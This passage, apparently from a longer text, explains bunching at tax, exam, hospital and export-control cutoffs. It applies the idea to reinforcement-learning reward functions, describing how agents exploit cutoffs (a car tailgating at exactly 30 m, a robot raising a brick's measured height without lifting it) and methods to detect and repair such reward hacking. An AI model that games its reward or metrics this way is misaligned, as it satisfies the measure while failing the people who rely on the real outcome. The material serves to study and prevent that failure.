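The driving studies do not establish whether agents gather beside cutoffs. Economists have measured this tendency in people and firms, and call it bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just on the favourable side of a cutoff. Tax returns, exam scores and hospital records contain enough cases to estimate how many moved to a cutoff, how far they moved, and how many did not move even though they would have benefited.

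### Notches, kinks and dominated ranges

Suppose a country taxes income at 10% up to 100,000 rupees and at 15% above that. If the cutoff is a kink, the 15% rate applies only to income above 100,000, so the tax on each additional rupee rises at the cutoff but the total tax doesn't jump. If the cutoff is a notch, the 15% rate applies to a person's whole income once it passes 100,000, so the first rupee over the cutoff adds about 5,000 rupees to the tax bill.

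| Income | Kept with a kink | Kept with a notch |
|---|---|---|
| 95,000 | 85,500 | 85,500 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| 101,000 | 90,850 | 85,850 |
| 105,882 | 95,000 | 90,000 |
| 110,000 | 98,500 | 93,500 |

Under the notch, a person who earns 101,000 keeps 4,150 less than a person who earns 100,000. Income has to reach 105,882 before the higher earner catches up. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, call such a stretch strictly dominated, because anyone in it could work less and have more money. If t is the lower rate, Δt the increase and z* the cutoff, the width of the dominated range is:

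width = Δt · z* / (1 − t − Δt) = 0.05 × 100,000 / 0.85 = 5,882

A kink has no dominated range, since earning more always leaves a person with more.

In these terms the 30 m gap rule is a notch, and CaRL's penalty for speeding, which has no jump, is a kink.

### Who moves to the cutoff

Some people well above 105,882 will also move down, because the extra money no longer repays the extra work. To work out how many, Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, which includes a version of the same study, gives each person a potential income n and this measure of well-being:

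u = z − T(z) − n / (1 + 1/e) · (z/n)^(1 + 1/e)

Here z is income, T(z) is the tax on it, and the last term is the cost of the effort needed to earn it. The elasticity e measures how strongly people respond to tax. If e is 0.1, people earn 0.1% more when the share of each extra rupee they keep rises by 1%.

Suppose e = 0.1 and everyone initially faces a flat 10% tax. When the notch is introduced, people who earned up to 100,000 don't change anything. A person who earned 101,000 can drop to 100,000 and give up almost nothing, so that person moves. People with higher original incomes give up more by moving, and above some income, moving is no longer worthwhile.

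That point is an original income of about 114,350. Someone there can move down to the cutoff and keep 90,000. Their best alternative is to stay above the cutoff, earn about 113,700 and keep 96,640 after tax. The extra 6,640 just makes up for the extra effort, so this person is indifferent between the two. Everyone who used to earn between 100,000 and 114,350 therefore moves to the cutoff, and nobody ends up between 100,000 and 113,700. A chart of incomes shows a spike at the cutoff with a hole above it. The same calculation gave the car its give-up point, except that taxpayers come down to the cutoff and cars drop back to it.

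With the same elasticity, the kink draws in only people who earned up to about 570 above the cutoff, a range one twenty-fifth as wide as the notch's. If people didn't respond to tax rates at all (e = 0), the kink would move nobody, but the notch would still empty the dominated range.

In real data, elasticities differ, so the hole fills in gradually with people who are less willing to cut their income. Others would gain by cutting theirs but don't, perhaps because their hours are fixed or they have never looked at the tax schedule. Economists call such obstacles frictions. In the dominated range, the model can explain anyone who remains only by frictions.

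### Estimating the size of the spike

The difficulty is that nobody can observe what people would have earned without the notch. The bunching estimator reconstructs this from the incomes further away:

1. Sort incomes into narrow bins and count the people in each.
2. Set aside the bins near the cutoff and fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the remaining counts.
3. Read off the curve's value in each bin that was set aside. This is the expected count.
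4. Add up the excess of observed over expected people on the favourable side, and the shortfall on the other.
5. Divide the excess by the expected count per bin.

Researchers can usually see where the spike at the cutoff begins, but not where the hole above it ends, because the hole fades out gradually. Kleven and Waseem's method therefore starts with a narrow range above the cutoff and widens it until the number of people missing from that range equals the excess in the spike, since those extra people moved there from above the cutoff.

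Here is an example with invented counts for the notch at 100,000. The bins are 1,000 rupees wide and the fitted curve happens to be flat, at 1,000 people per bin:

| Income | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98,001–100,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | +4,000 |
| 100,001–105,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | −2,000 |
| 105,001–115,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | −2,000 |

The excess is 4,000 / 1,000 = 4 bins, so the spike contains as many extra people as would normally earn within the next 4,000 rupees.

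Taken at face value, 4,000 is too small. Even people with an elasticity of zero should move from anywhere in the dominated range, which is 5,882 wide. The second row explains the discrepancy. It lies wholly inside the dominated range, and 3,000 of the expected 5,000 people are still there, so 60% didn't respond. If the same share fails to respond everywhere, the response without frictions would be:

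4 / (1 − 0.6) = 10 bins, or 10,000 rupees

This figure is probably too low, because people further from the cutoff have less to gain by moving, so smaller obstacles will stop them. The observed and expected counts meet again at 115,000, which gives an upper estimate of 15,000 rupees. Under the model above, the two figures correspond to elasticities of about 0.04 and 0.11.

The method depends on the assumption that the income distribution would be smooth without the notch. Tax cutoffs tend to be round numbers, and people like to report round incomes, so some of the people who reported 100,000 would have done so anyway. To account for this, Kleven and Waseem separately analysed people who didn't report exact thousands. For the full sample, they compared each cutoff with equally round incomes where the tax didn't change.

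### Taxpayers who stayed where they lost money

Pakistan's income tax suited the method because every bracket had its own rate on the whole income, and so every bracket began with a notch. Waseem describes about four million tax records from 2006 to 2009. The results below leave out people who reported exact thousands:

| | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Notches in the schedule | 13 | 20 |
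| Extra tax for one rupee above 500,000 | 12,500 | 5,000 |
| Excess, in multiples of the expected count | 1.7 to 5.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Share in dominated ranges who didn't respond | 51% to 86% | Up to about 90% |
| Estimated response without frictions | 5% to 15% of income | Mostly 2% to 5% |

Incomes bunched sharply below every notch studied, but most people who could have gained by earning or reporting less did not do so. For the self-employed, each of the four notches examined most closely took 2.5% of gross income. Those who knew about the notch but stayed above it must have thought that moving below it was at least as bad as losing that much.

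Taxpayers had to work out their own tax, and some wrote down an amount that didn't match their income. About 15% to 30% of people in dominated ranges made this error, compared with 5% to 10% of those just below the cutoffs. Experience helped people leave the dominated ranges. Almost everyone had left after three years, though new people kept arriving.

*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012), an earlier version of the study, uses a 2008 reform to check whether the notches caused the spikes. The reform let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks instead. The spike and the hole disappeared wherever a notch did. The new kinks produced at most a little bunching, too little to distinguish from chance.

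Another Pakistani notch applied the higher self-employed tax rates to all of a person's income if at least half of it came from self-employment. Many people reported a self-employment share below 50%, and fewer than expected reported shares from 50% up to 87%, so the most responsive people cut their reported share by at least 37 percentage points. Some reported shares well below the cutoff rather than just under it.

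Taxpayers also clustered at exactly 50%, even though the higher rates applied there. At every other notch in the system, the cutoff was on the low-tax side. Waseem suggests that these taxpayers either assumed the same was true here or split their income evenly on the form because they didn't know the real proportions.

People can also react to a cutoff as if it were sharper than it is. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* finds that South African individuals and firms seem to treat the income at which tax first becomes payable as a notch, although it is only a kink.

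### Real change and relabelling

A taxpayer can get below a cutoff by earning less or by reporting less. The spike in reported incomes below the cutoff looks the same either way, but only earning less changes how much work gets done. Designers of reward functions have the same problem when they measure a proxy. For example, the brick-stacking robot raised the measured height of the brick without lifting it.

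Kleven and Waseem separated real changes in earnings from misreporting among Pakistani wage earners by comparing the spike in taxable income with the spike in wages that employers reported to the tax authority, which are hard to falsify. They estimated that about two-thirds of the response was real.

The result for firms was very different. Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2015), in *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity*, studied Pakistan's minimum tax, under which a firm calculates a tax on its profits and a tax on its sales and pays the larger. For most firms, according to Waseem's thesis, the rates were 35% of profit and 0.5% of sales, so the two taxes were equal when profit was 0.5/35 = 1.43% of sales. Below that point, exaggerating costs saved a firm nothing, because it paid the tax on sales regardless. Firms that would otherwise have reported lower profits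 therefore had a reason to report 1.43%.

They did stop there, and the spike moved with the rules:

| Firms and years | Cutoff, as profit in % of sales | Excess, in bins |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rate, 2006, 2007 and 2009 | 1.43 | 4.44 |
| Reduced rate, 2006, 2007 and 2009 | 2.5 | 2.00 |
| Standard rate, 2010 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Standard rate, 2008, no tax on sales | None | 0.02 |

Could the firms have changed their production instead of their accounts? In the model, the change in profit rate that comes from real output is the square of the sales tax divided by the profit tax, multiplied by the elasticity of output:

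change in profit rate = (0.005² / 0.35) × elasticity = 0.00007 × elasticity

The first row's excess of 4.44 bins, each 0.214 percentage points wide, corresponds to a change of 0.0095. Changes in real production could explain this only if the elasticity were about 133, meaning that firms would cut output by roughly two-thirds in response to a 0.5% tax on sales. No firm responds that strongly, so most of the spike must come from how firms report their costs. Best and colleagues estimate that taxing sales reduced evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income. The relabelling helped the government here because firms were moving back towards honest accounts.

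Carmakers also face notches. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) examined the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which rises in steps as fuel economy gets worse, and the fuel-economy labels on new cars. Carmakers adjusted their ratings just enough to qualify for a lower tax or a better label. A regulator can't infer how much fuel drivers save from a spike in ratings alone. Even if every improvement is real, a carmaker gains most from improving models that fall slightly short of a cutoff, much as the gap rule moved the car at 28 m but not the tailgater at 12 m.

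### Exam scores at 55 and 65

In New York, pupils must pass Regents Examinations in five core subjects to finish high school. Scores run from 0 to 100, with important cutoffs at 55 and 65. For years, teachers marked exams taken at their own schools.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed 1.6 million of these exams from 2004 to 2010 in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*. Too few scores fell just below each cutoff and too many fell at or just above it. Using a version of the bunching estimator, they estimated that teachers had raised about 6% of all scores to reach a cutoff, and 44% of those close enough to a cutoff to be worth raising.

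Pupils can't have aimed for 65, because only the markers had the charts that convert raw points into final scores. The shape of the spike is also consistent with markers adding points. In English, one more point on an essay typically raised the final score by four, so a 63 became a 67, and the extra scores were spread over a few points above 65.

One marking rule made manipulation easy. Schools had to mark maths and science exams again if they scored between 60 and 64, but not if they scored 65. Re-marking could therefore help pupils who had narrowly missed 65 through bad luck, without catching those who had reached it through good luck. When the state banned this re-marking in 2011, manipulation dropped by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking.

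Inflating a pupil's score doesn't change what the pupil knows, but it still had large effects on pupils' lives. Dee and colleagues compared pupils who were likely and unlikely to have benefited from inflated scores, before and after the reforms. Having a score raised over the cutoff increased a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points. But it reduced the chance of meeting the requirements for the advanced diploma by 9.8 points, probably because pupils who should have repeated a course moved on to the next one without learning the basics.

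Dee and colleagues think teachers manipulated scores largely to spare pupils the consequences of failing. School ratings and teachers' pay don't explain the manipulation well, and they couldn't account for how widely it varied between schools, from 24% of borderline scores at the 10th percentile to almost 60% at the 90th.

### Four hours in an emergency department

In 2004, England set a target for 98% of patients to leave the emergency department within four hours, whether for home, a ward or another hospital. The government later lowered the target to 95%. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than double the average payment it received for treating a patient. Computer systems alerted staff when a patient was approaching the four-hour limit.

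*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) studied 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013 and found a very large spike in departures at four hours. The target shortened affected patients' stays by an estimated 21 minutes on average. Patients who left before four hours but would otherwise have stayed longer had stays 59 minutes shorter.

Hospitals had two obvious ways to cheat. Staff could write down a false time, which would leave too many recorded times ending in certain digits. Gruber and colleagues checked the last digits and concluded that less than 1% of records were likely to be wrong. Hospitals could also admit the patient, because waiting time counted only until the decision to admit. Admissions rose, and the additional patients received little treatment on the wards, which suggests that some were admitted just so that the rest of their wait wouldn't count. Government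 payments for inpatient care rose by about 5% as a result.

Patients nevertheless appear to have benefited. Among those affected by the target, deaths within 30 days fell by 14%. The effect shrank to 3% after a year.

Patients who stay longest are often the sickest, so moving their departures to just before four hours raises the death rate at that point even if the target harms nobody. Gruber and colleagues estimated how much this reshuffling alone would raise the death rate and measured the target's effect relative to that estimate. Their calculation assumes that the patients whom staff hurried along were typical of all those who would have stayed past four hours, and tests on age and other characteristics support this assumption. The estimate also compares hospitals with and without the deadline while holding their staff and equipment fixed, so it doesn't cover everything that changed when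 the target was introduced in 2004.

The shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, seem to have saved the lives. When wards were less crowded, the target led to more admissions but no larger fall in deaths. Deaths fell more in patient groups whose waits fell more, and mostly among people with conditions that need quick treatment. Medical Xpress' *5 hour+ emergency care wait before admission linked to heightened death risk* (2022) reports a consistent result from a separate study of more than five million patients, which found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours.

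The four-hour cutoff had no special medical meaning, and staff met it partly by relabelling patients. It still improved the outcome that mattered most, because most ways of meeting it involved treating patients sooner.

### A chip limit with two conditions

Adding a condition to a rule narrows the cases it covers, which closes loopholes if the rule rewards something but opens them if the rule forbids something.

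The US Commerce Department's export controls of October 2022 are an example. They required a licence to sell certain advanced chips to China, but only if a chip met two conditions:

- **Computing performance of at least 4,800.** This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
- **A transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second** for exchanging data with other chips.

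Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 when multiplied by 16 bits, and it transferred exactly 600 gigabytes per second. For the Chinese market, Nvidia released the A800, which had the same computing performance but transferred only 400 gigabytes per second. Because the rule restricted only chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia could avoid it by reducing the feature that mattered less to buyers. The slower connection did reduce performance, but mainly when many chips worked together.

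In October 2023 the department dropped the transfer rate as a condition, so any chip with a performance of at least 4,800 needed a licence, including the A800. It also added a test of performance per unit of chip area, which covered some less powerful chips that buyers might otherwise have combined in larger numbers. The department has revised the controls several times since.

### How far the comparison with trained agents goes

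Like a taxpayer or a carmaker, a learning agent can weigh a fixed gain against the effort of reaching a cutoff, and all three may find it easier to change the measurement than the thing measured. The distribution of cases around institutional cutoffs carries over less well to learning agents.

Economists can interpret a hole in the income distribution because the distribution covers millions of people with different abilities and costs. An agent is usually one policy with one set of trade-offs, and its records vary because traffic, starting positions and random actions vary. If it meets nearly identical situations every time, its records form a single narrow peak. That peak might have been in the same place without the cutoff, and there is no surrounding distribution from which to estimate whether it would have been.

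Artificial agents and people also differ in attention. A majority of Pakistani taxpayers in dominated ranges stayed there, while Bewley and colleagues' jets rarely dropped below their altitude cutoff. A planner that compares many possible flights is likely to find a jump that a busy taxpayer overlooks. We should therefore expect a capable agent's response to look more like the estimates without frictions than like the spikes observed in people.

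However, agents can face a friction that taxpayers do not. A learner that tries only small changes may never reach a distant cutoff, whereas a taxpayer can read the schedule and go straight to it.

Institutions also change their rules once they notice how people respond to them. New York took years to change its marking, and the Commerce Department took one year to change its chip limits. A reward function often stays fixed for a whole training run, which gives an agent thousands of episodes to exploit it. Bewley and Lecue's second maze and landing runs were closer to the institutional pattern, because a person kept giving feedback as new habits appeared.

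The people in these cases cared about more than the rule. Doctors under pressure to clear patients within four hours could have met the target by sending everyone home untreated at three hours and 59 minutes, but they still wanted their patients to live. An agent trained only on that target would have no reason to avoid sending patients home untreated.

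## Finding and reducing cutoff exploits

The designer of a reward function can read every rule, log every step and retrain the agent under a slightly different rule, whereas economists who study a tax notch have to rely on existing records. No single check finds every cutoff exploit, so designers need several, and it makes sense to start with those that require no training.

### Checks before training

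To notice a missing test, a reader needs a list of what matters, preferably one written before they look at the tree. Knox and colleagues' list for driving includes progress, journey time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. A reward function that omits an item does not score it. Knox and colleagues treat an omission as a warning, not as proof of a fault.

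A tree's tests are harder to put into words when its inputs are images. For each test, Kalra and Brown sorted recorded video game screens by how strongly the test sent them to the left branch, then looked at the screens at both ends. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, one end showed walls with many bricks missing. The tree had learned to reward gaps in the wall, and they found no sign that it detected the ball hitting a brick, which is what the game rewards. They also found leaves that no screen reached.

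Next, the designer should count the recorded steps behind each leaf, to find leaves like the one in the jet-chasing tree that rested on a single step. The count of separate trajectories also matters, because a hundred steps from one drive all have that drive's score. The designer should also print the lowest and highest recorded value of each feature, to see where a leaf's reward applies beyond the data.

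### Time spent in each region

Once training starts, a log of the steps the agent takes in each region shows where the reward comes from. Bewley and Lecue kept this log for all 1,000 episodes with their simulated car. Multiplying each region's step count by its reward gives a learning curve for that region, and adding these curves gives the usual curve of total reward.

Different behavior can produce the same total reward. In the four-box tree for the following car, a drive with 70 steps in the best box and 30 in the box worth nothing returns 700. A drive with 60 steps in the best box, 20 in the box worth 5 and 20 in the box worth nothing also returns 700, although that car spent a fifth of its time at high speed. In the log for the simulated car, the agent had settled for moderate rewards in two regions away from the goal, and the reason was visible in the tests leading to those regions.

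The log can't distinguish a car that keeps 30.2 m from one that keeps 60 m, so cutoffs need a closer look.

### A histogram around the cutoff

The bunching estimator compares the number of cases near a cutoff with the number expected there without the cutoff. Economists have to estimate the expected number from a curve, but a designer can measure it by training a second agent without the gap rule and running both agents through the same traffic.

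Suppose each agent makes 10,000 test drives, and we record one typical gap per drive. Counting every step would make a single long drive look like hundreds of independent cases. With invented counts, the bins near the cutoff might look like this:

| Gap | Without the rule | With the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–26 m | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 26–28 m | 480 | 230 | −250 |
| 28–30 m | 460 | 80 | −380 |
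| 30–32 m | 440 | 1,070 | +630 |
| 32–34 m | 420 | 420 | 0 |

The excess is 630 drives, which matches the 630 missing from the two bins below the cutoff. The control agent has 220 drives per metre just above the cutoff, so the excess equals:

630 / 220 = 2.9 m

The spike therefore contains as many extra drives as would normally fall within 2.9 m. For a car with a scatter of 0.5 m, crossing is worthwhile from up to 8.8 m away. This agent has found only part of the available gain, perhaps because it learns in small steps. Longer training could enlarge the spike.

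The spike is real, because chance would move a count of 440 by only about 20. But it doesn't prove an exploit, because the cutoff may be in the right place. Suppose 250 of the 1,070 drives in the spike were at 25 m/s or more and the rest at 20 m/s or less. With the earlier reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the slower cars need at most 30 m to stop safely, so the rule worked as intended for them. The faster cars need at least 37.5 m. Only those 250 drives might be exploits, and the histogram alone doesn't show which drives they are.

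A spike can also have another cause, such as the limited choice of accelerations in the Tartu experiment. Comparing the agent with a control agent helps rule out such causes.

A flat histogram also doesn't prove that a reward function is free of exploits. The cart that balanced its pole while running off the track had no cutoff for its positions to cluster at, because the reward function was missing a test on position.

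### Moving the cutoff

The designer can test whether a cutoff causes a behaviour by moving the cutoff slightly and retraining. The formula for the car's margin depends on the jump, the scatter and the lost progress, but not on the cutoff itself. If the cutoff moves from 30 m to 32 m, the average gap of a car with a scatter of 0.5 m should grow from 31.02 m to 33.02 m. If the gap stays near 31 m, something other than the cutoff is keeping it there. Best and colleagues used the same reasoning when they showed that the spike in Pakistani firms' profits moved with the tax rates.

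One run of each version isn't enough, since training is partly random. Suppose the average gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. With five runs at each cutoff, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of:

0.5 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.32 m

A shift of 2 m would be six times that, but a shift of 0.3 m would be too small to distinguish from the noise. The designer therefore has to move the cutoff far enough to produce a detectable shift, but not so far that the task changes much. Ten training runs can be expensive, but an agent that plans afresh at every step, like the simulated jets, needs no retraining. The designer can change the cutoff in the reward and let the agent plan again.

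If the car follows the cutoff, the cutoff is steering it. Whether it steers the car somewhere bad is a separate matter.

### Scoring a corrected trajectory

Knox and colleagues propose a test in which the designer takes a trajectory that contains the suspect behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and computes the return of both versions. If the version the designer judges to be worse has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

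Take a car that follows at 30 m for 100 steps while travelling at 30 m/s. The corrected version keeps 45 m, the least it needs to stop in time:

| | Gap rule | Extra loss of progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, 30 m | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Corrected, 45 m | 1,000 | −1,500 | −500 |

The dangerous drive scores 1,500 higher, so this is an exploit. If the car loses no progress by dropping back, the two drives score the same. The reward then neither encourages nor discourages tailgating, and the agent may end up at either gap.

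The test suits reward trees because their returns are sums over steps. Only the steps that moved to a different region can change the tree's part of the total, and a reader can list them. But the test needs a trajectory that somebody already finds suspicious. Knox and colleagues note that some loopholes limit performance without dominating it, and these are harder to spot by watching.

### Fixing the measurement first

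A designer who responds to an exploit by adjusting a number, retraining and looking again may miss problems that appear only in other settings. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers tend to tune the reward on short training runs and then train the final agent for longer. Tuning also favours the learning algorithm in use at the time.

They accept changes of this kind when the designer is adjusting a separate shaping reward, or when watching the agent has taught the designer something about what the task requires and the change brings the reward closer to those requirements. Raising the jump at 30 m because fast cars look unsafe meets neither condition. Replacing the test with "gap at least 1.5 times the speed" meets the second, because it corrects what the rule measures. A fast car will still settle near the cutoff, but at 45 m instead of 30 m.

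Most of the repairs below change the shape of the reward around a cutoff. They work best when the cutoff is roughly in the right place, and none of them determines where it should be.

### Soft splits

A soft split replaces the yes-or-no answer with a probability that rises smoothly across the cutoff. For one feature, in the form that Kalra and Brown use:

p(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(m − c)))

Here m is the gap, c is the cutoff and β is the steepness. At the cutoff, p is one half. The tree's soft output is the average of the leaf rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. A very large β brings back the ordinary hard split.

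For a car without scatter, the reward becomes B · p(m) − k · m, with B = 10 and k = 1 as before. At the best gap, the slope of the soft step equals the cost of another metre:

β · B · p · (1 − p) = k

Solving this for the larger value of p gives:

p = ½ · (1 + √(1 − 4k / (βB)))

m − c = (1/β) · ln(p / (1 − p))

With β = 1, p is 0.887 and the best gap is 2.06 m past the cutoff. The other columns follow from the same formulas:

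| Steepness per metre | Distance over which p rises from 10% to 90% | Best gap past the cutoff | Share of the jump earned there | Furthest shortfall worth closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard split | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10 m |
| 4 | 1.1 m | 0.91 m | 97% | 8.8 m |
| 1 | 4.4 m | 2.06 m | 89% | 6.8 m |
| 0.5 | 8.8 m | 1.92 m | 72% | 4.2 m |

Softening the cutoff moves the resting point but does not remove it. The margin is at most about 2.2 m at any steepness, so a fast car that needs 45 m is still far too close. Below a steepness of 0.4, the soft step never rises faster than 1 per metre, which is the reward lost for each extra metre of gap, so no gap near the cutoff is best and the car ignores the rule.

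A soft split does provide a signal for learners that take small steps. The slope outweighs the cost of progress over the same distance on both sides of the cutoff, so with β = 1 a car can start up to 2.06 m short and still follow the slope across. A car at 12 m gets no more help than before. The last column shows that as the split softens, crossing is worthwhile for fewer cars.

Soft splits also make the reward harder to explain. In the four-box tree, a car with a gap of 31 m and a speed of 19 m/s earns 10 under hard splits, for reasons a person can state in one line. If both tests are soft with a steepness of 1, the car has a 73% chance of passing each, and its reward is:

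0.534 × 10 + 0.197 × 5 + 0.197 × 0 + 0.072 × (−10) = 5.6

Every leaf contributes, including the one for tailgating at high speed.

### Soft and hard outputs in training

Kalra and Brown trained trees with soft splits, then gave agents either the soft average or the reward of the most likely leaf. In one set of tasks, the agent moved around a grid of handwritten digits, with each digit's value as its reward. The first two rows show the agent's return as a percentage of the best possible, averaged over 100 grids. The other rows show average game scores over ten training runs. "Balanced" means that training also pushed each split to send about half of the screens each way.

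| Task | Soft output | Hard output | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 3 | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0 to 9 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Breakout | 20.2 | 50.0 | 58.3 |
| Breakout, balanced | 83.5 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| Beam Rider | 237.2 | 189.4 | 323.1 |
| Beam Rider, balanced | 39.9 | 107.6 | 323.1 |

Soft output was better on both grids and in two of the four game comparisons. The game averages depend heavily on a few lucky runs; the score of 83.5, for example, has a standard deviation of 130.9. If we average only the middle half of the results, soft output is better in three of the four game comparisons, and the neural network scores higher than every tree.

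The grid results above come from trees whose leaves could take any value in a range. When leaf values were instead limited to a list of whole-number rewards, soft and hard output scored the same (71.7% on the smaller grid and 79.6% on the larger). On the smaller grid, those trees had learned very steep splits, so averaging the leaves changed almost nothing.

Kalra and Brown suspect that hard output gives too sparse a signal in the games, which fits the arithmetic for the car. Their best game scores came from soft output, which has no single path for a person to follow. A designer could train an agent on the soft reward and read the hard tree, but the agent would then maximise a slightly different reward from the one the designer read.

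### Slopes inside the leaves

A designer can let the reward change within each region instead of blurring the border. A slope in the lower leaf helps cars that are too far from the border for a soft split to affect. If the reward below 30 m rises by 1.5 for each metre, a car at 12 m gains a net 0.5 for each metre it drops back, after subtracting the reward lost from slower progress. The same incentive applies wherever the car starts below 30 m.

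In the upper leaf, a straight slope gives the designer little control over where the car stops. If the reward rises by 0.9 per metre past 30 m, the car stops at 30 m because each extra metre carries a penalty of 1. If it rises by 1.1, the car keeps dropping back for as long as the leaf continues. To make cars stop at 45 m, the designer has to end the slope there, which adds another cutoff. This cutoff would be a kink rather than a notch, so a small error in the car's position would reduce the reward only slightly.

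A leaf that slopes in ten features needs eleven numbers instead of one, so a reader can no longer take in its reward at a glance. Slopes learned from data can also be badly wrong outside the range of that data, where a flat leaf makes a smaller error. If a program fits a rise of 0.1 per metre to gaps between 30 m and 60 m, the reward at 500 m is 44 higher than at 60 m, although nobody judged a drive with such a gap.

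### Signed distance to a limit

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "the gap always stays at 30 m or more". Its robustness score measures by how much behaviour meets or misses a requirement. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the score for a condition f(x) ≥ μ as f(x) − μ. With a 30 m minimum, a gap of 33 m scores 3 and a gap of 28 m scores −2.

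Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, use a related language whose scores combine by simple rules:

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | The lower of the two scores |
| A or B | The higher of the two scores |
| Always A | The lowest score of A at any time |
| Eventually A | The highest score of A at any time |

A positive total guarantees that the behaviour meets the whole requirement. Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, the score is also higher for a car at 13 m than for one at 12 m.

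Li and colleagues compared the robustness reward with two others on a simulated arm with three joints. One was a stepped reward of 5 near the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. The other was a weighted sum of distances, with weights chosen by a search. When the arm only had to reach one goal, the tuned distance reward did about as well as the robustness reward. When it had to visit three goals in order, the robustness reward did much better than both, and the arm learned nothing useful from the stepped reward. The team measured success by the robustness score itself, which favours the agents trained on it. A test on a real robot is more convincing. The robot put bread in a toaster in all ten trials when trained on the robustness reward, but did not learn when to open its gripper when trained on a hand-designed distance reward.

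The method's main weakness is its sensitivity to units. Suppose the requirement is "gap at least 30 m and speed below 20 m/s", and a car has a gap of 45 m at 19 m/s. Its margins are 15 and 1, and its score is the lower of the two. A larger gap wouldn't raise the score, but slowing to 5 m/s would raise it to 15, so an agent trained on this score alone would drive far too slowly on a motorway. The designer has to rescale the conditions so that a comfortable margin counts the same in each. Li and colleagues did this by hand for the gripper.

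Taking the lowest or highest score also creates points where the reward's slope changes abruptly. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) replaces these operations with smooth approximations and proves that similar guarantees hold. Learning was also considerably faster with these approximations.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) raise two further problems in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*. First, the score of "always" depends on the whole history, so the agent needs a memory of what has happened. Second, once the gap has fallen to 20 m, the drive can score no higher than −10, so the car loses nothing by keeping a gap of only 21 m from then on.

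The average score can also mislead. A policy that falls 1 m short in nine drives out of ten and has 20 m to spare in the tenth averages 1.1. A policy that always has 1 m to spare never breaks the rule but averages only 1.

Bozkurt and colleagues therefore reward the probability of meeting the requirement. Their program tracks the agent's progress on each part of the requirement and the time remaining, and adds this record to the agent's observations. In simulated control tasks, agents trained this way met the requirements more often than agents trained on robustness, and also scored higher on robustness. The record can grow without limit, so in practice the program caps its length and treats anything beyond the cap as a failure.

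### More and smaller steps

A designer who wants to keep flat regions can split one large jump in reward into several smaller ones. Suppose a car's gap averages 12 m with a scatter of 2 m. If the reward has a single jump of 40 at 30 m, the cutoff is nine standard deviations away and the car will never discover it. If the same 40 is spread over ten jumps of 4, one every 3 m from 3 m to 30 m, the scatter blurs the steps into a ramp that rises by 4/3 per metre. That is more than the car loses per metre by widening its gap, so it widens the gap all the way to 30 m.

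With the single jump of 40, a car that gets across the 30 m cutoff aims for an average gap of 34.1 m and falls short of 30 m about 2% of the time. With ten small jumps, the car stops sooner because only the last few jumps matter near 30 m. The best average gap is then 30.3 m, and the car spends 44% of its time below the cutoff. A larger final jump would restore the margin. The stepped reward for CERN's proton beams had such a jump, giving far more for passing the last cutoff than for passing the others.

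The tree also grows from two leaves to eleven. If the designer rewards the agent for entering each step, they need potential-based shaping to stop it from collecting the same reward twice.

### Hidden random cutoffs

Another way to keep an agent from stopping exactly at a cutoff is to vary the cutoff. Suppose a car has no scatter, and at every step the reward program draws a new cutoff from a bell curve centred on 30 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. The car has to choose its gap without seeing the draw. At a gap of m, its average reward is:

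B · Φ((m − 30) / 2) − k · m

This is the same formula as for a car with a scatter of 2 m and a fixed cutoff, so the best margin is again 2.35 m. The driving is better, because a car with scatter spends 12% of the time below 30 m, while this one stays at 32.35 m, even though it falls below the drawn cutoff 12% of the time.

The program has to keep drawing new cutoffs. If it keeps one cutoff for the whole run, the agent can find that cutoff from the rewards, however well the designer hides it. If the agent sees each draw in advance, it stops exactly at the cutoff, and its average gap falls back to 30 m.

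A soft split gives the same average reward as a random cutoff with logistic noise. Bozkurt and colleagues treat each measurement as if the program read it through random noise, either normal or logistic. With logistic noise, the probability of passing is exactly the soft split's p(m). For the car at 32.35 m, the random cutoff gives a reward of 10 on most steps and 0 on the rest. This adds noise with a standard deviation of about 3, which the learner has to average out. An agent that maximises its average return gains the same from both methods, so a designer who can award fractions of the jump has little reason to draw cutoffs at random. Random cutoffs are more useful when each result has to be a pass or a fail.

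### When randomness deters gaming

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules that people know about and can adapt to, such as a lender's test for a loan. In the standard model, the rule-maker announces a rule, and people change their measured features if a better decision is worth the effort or expense. These changes don't affect whether they deserve the better decision.

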